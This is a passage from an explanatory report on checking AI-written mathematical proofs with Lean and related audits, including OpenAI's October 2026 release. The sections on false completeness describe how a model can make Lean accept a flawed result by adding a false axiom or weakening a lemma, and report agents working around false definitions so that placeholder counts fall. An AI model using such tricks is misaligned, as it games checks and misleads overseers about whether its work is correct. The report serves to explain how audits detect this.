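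To test the method on research mathematics, Barkallah and colleagues used solutions from First Proof's second batch. They excluded one system whose proofs had very many errors, and kept only solutions that the referees unanimously judged essentially flawless or unanimously sent back for major revision. This left 16 proofs, 3 sound and 13 flawed, with 24 errors in total. One of these errors is a clear example of a covered gap, in which the proof asserts without argument that a duality reverses a certain relation.

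GPT-5.5 checked each proof in modules and, for comparison, as a whole with a plain prompt. Both methods included instructions to look up definitions, check citations and search for counterexamples. In a single run, it found 66% of the errors with modules and 54% without. About 77% of its objections matched a referee's with modules, and 76% without. Repeated runs raised the share of errors found to 71% with modules but hardly changed it without them.

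In a single run, the modular method found about three more of the 24 errors, and GPT-5.5 itself judged which of its objections matched the errors. But the method also did better in two larger tests. On 200 competition proofs, it raised 28% fewer false objections per proof after eight runs. On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected mistakes, it found more of the mistakes, although both methods missed roughly 40% of them after eight runs.

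Part of the benefit seems to come from the rewriting itself. In the competition test, a model that read the whole rewritten proof at once still did better than one that read the original. But rewriting can remove a gap, because a translator that supplies a missing step produces a sound module from an unsound proof. Barkallah and colleagues try to prevent this by comparing the translation with the original and correcting any differences.

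Pseudo-formalization makes a proof state each claim separately, alongside its premises, but it doesn't force a model to declare a gap the way Lean does. The format still allows "by a standard residue argument" as a proof, so a model has to detect that the phrase proves nothing. Barkallah and colleagues suggest training models to write proofs in this format from the start, which would remove the need to translate them.

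### How false completeness returns

Lean guarantees only that the formal statement follows from the axioms, so a file with no `sorry` can still fail to prove what its author claims.

The simplest way is to add an axiom. If we delete the `sorry` in the example and declare `has_factor` as an `axiom` instead of a `theorem`, the warning disappears. In the 4k+1 version, the axiom would be false, and we could use it to prove anything in Lean.

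The model can also weaken the lemma, for example by adding the assumption that N is even. No even number leaves remainder 3 on division by 4, so the weakened lemma is true but applies to no number. Lean therefore accepts a one-line proof of `has_factor`, without any `sorry` or axiom.

The theorem or one of its definitions can also be misstated by accident. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026; not the Feng of the number-game study) used AI agents to turn a logic textbook into 85,000 lines of Lean. One of the book's rules lets a reader pass from a statement about y to the same statement about everything, provided that y isn't mentioned in the assumptions. Without that condition, one could assume that y is even and conclude that all numbers are even. The condition comes at the end of a long definition, and the agent left it out, but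 Lean still accepted the definition. Later, an agent repeatedly failed to prove a theorem about the rule and couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong, until a human expert traced the problem.

People make these mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians formalised 50 statements by hand and reviewed them. AI audits then found mistakes in 11. For another 7, they found that the original Annals paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, that its theorem needs to be true. FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 corrections by October 2026.

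*Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with its Lean version and argue that parts of the two don't match. They treat the written proof's correctness as a separate question.

#### What audits can check

A program can find axioms added to a proof. In a contest with research-level number theory problems, Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (*Ramanujan Challenge Results*, 2026) used a script that builds each Lean submission and lists every `sorry`, `admit` and `axiom`, along with the theorems that depend on non-standard axioms. A Lean expert then checked whether the definitions matched the problem. Code that assumed a known theorem without proof could count only as partial. If the definitions didn't match the problem, the code was classed as having "major issues", even if it compiled.

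A program can also catch a weakened lemma if someone has specified the original statement in advance. Theo accepts a proof only if its statement matches the original byte for byte, which stops a prover from making its task easier by changing the statement.

A reader has to judge whether the original statement is right. Theo deletes the comments from the Lean code, because they could bias the judge, and has one model translate the code back into ordinary language so that another can compare it with the paper. Feng and colleagues' system instead tries to prove a theorem's negation when agents can't prove the theorem. If it succeeds, the formal statement is wrong. This would quickly expose the 4k+1 version of `has_factor`, but not the version that assumes N is even, since that one is true.

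Even with these audits, people only have to check the theorem, the definitions behind it and the axioms, not the thousands of lines of proof.

### Why a placeholder count is a poor measure of quality

Under Feng and colleagues' rules for formalisation, a statement that is faithful to the textbook counts as progress even if it contains a `sorry`, and a proved statement that doesn't match the textbook has to be undone. They don't measure progress by counting the placeholders that remain.

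The reason is partly practical. Agents that inherited a false definition tended to work around it instead of fixing it, and later proofs built on the workaround. Each of these proofs would have lowered the count. Feng and colleagues catalogued 13 ways in which formal statements differed from the book, including statements so loose that a meaningless example satisfies them and extra assumptions that silently narrow a claim.

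Compiling is also a weak test of whether a formalisation has the right meaning. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 formalised items from the textbook and could check its work with Lean, 98.5% of its submissions compiled, but only 18% matched the experts' version. The matching program is strict and probably rejected some valid alternatives, though hardly enough to explain the 80-point gap.

The count also doesn't measure how much of the proof each placeholder replaces. A model that writes `sorry` for an entire theorem has a count of one. If it reduces the same theorem to five routine lemmas and leaves them open, it has a count of five, even though it has completed most of the proof. A reward for fewer placeholders would rank the first attempt above the second, and a complete proof of a misstated theorem above both.

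The share of theorems proved depends on what one counts. Feng and colleagues report proving 86% of the theorems and lemmas, but also that 81 of 145 (56%) have fully machine-verified proofs. The difference may come from proofs that contain no `sorry` themselves but use lemmas that do.

### The October 2026 release

*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. They include the first proof that a whole vertical strip contains no zeros of the Riemann zeta function. The release is the largest case so far of formal and informal proofs appearing side by side.

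| | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Fully solved | 63% | 372 problems |
| Solved in special cases | 27% | 372 problems |
| Main result formalised in Lean | 42% | 719 manuscripts |

The first two figures come from Leech and colleagues, who also apply the 42% to the 372 problems, which seems to be a misreading. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Verge, bases the percentage on 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts. Many problems have more than one manuscript, so the share of problems with a full Lean certificate could be quite different.

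The 719 is presumably the original 722 minus the three that OpenAI withdrew on 7 October. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The withdrawals show how one faulty step can affect several papers when they build on each other. The 62-page solution of Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, for example, depends on two other results from the same release. In Lean, such a dependency would appear as a proved theorem, an axiom or a `sorry`, but in prose it looks like any other citation.

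The remaining step for the formalised results is to compare their statements with the original problems. Nobody had done this for the whole collection by 10 October. Some statements are easy to check. The theorem about the zeta function takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition, which leaves little room for a misstatement, and an outside check has reproduced the Lean result. Other statements need more care, and researchers have begun to study this kind of review, for instance in *LeanReviewBench* (2026).

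These counts, like the 14 repairs mentioned earlier, are from the first few days. OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more formalisations as it obtained them, so the formalised share has probably risen since.

### What formalising costs, and where it isn't possible

Formalising a research result used to take experts months or years, and it can still take a lot of their time. Experts spent about six person-months on the logic textbook and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, assumptions and core theorems. Liu and colleagues estimate that the lemmas of a single paper on real-time scheduling take several weeks to prove in Rocq, even for someone who knows the tools moderately well.

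Agents have made the work much cheaper. At the list price for model use, Theo's seven papers cost $13,681, about $2,000 each, ranging from $438 to $4,527. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues actually paid about $1,200 in total because they used a flat-rate subscription. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that OpenAI's model spent $100 to $1,000 on each result in the October release, so certifying a proof may cost more than finding it. Provers are also getting stronger. By 2 October, one system had produced Lean proofs for 40 of the 50 theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*.

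Coverage is a harder limit than price. Theo formalised a theorem that six statistical moments are enough to identify a mixture of two bell curves. It did not formalise the same paper's main result, a fast algorithm for learning the mixture, because it doesn't handle proofs about algorithms. In fields that Mathlib barely covers, someone has to write the definitions first, and an error in any of them can misstate the theorem.

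Outside mathematics and computer science, most arguments have no formal version. A biologist who infers from an experiment that a gene causes a disease relies on judgements about the measurements, the controls and the alternative explanations, and no kernel can check these. Barkallah and colleagues expect that separating premises from conclusions would help in the empirical sciences too, but they tested their format only on mathematics. A biologist's argument in that format would at least have a separate entry for the claim that nothing else explains the result, and a reader could see whether the argument gave any support for it.
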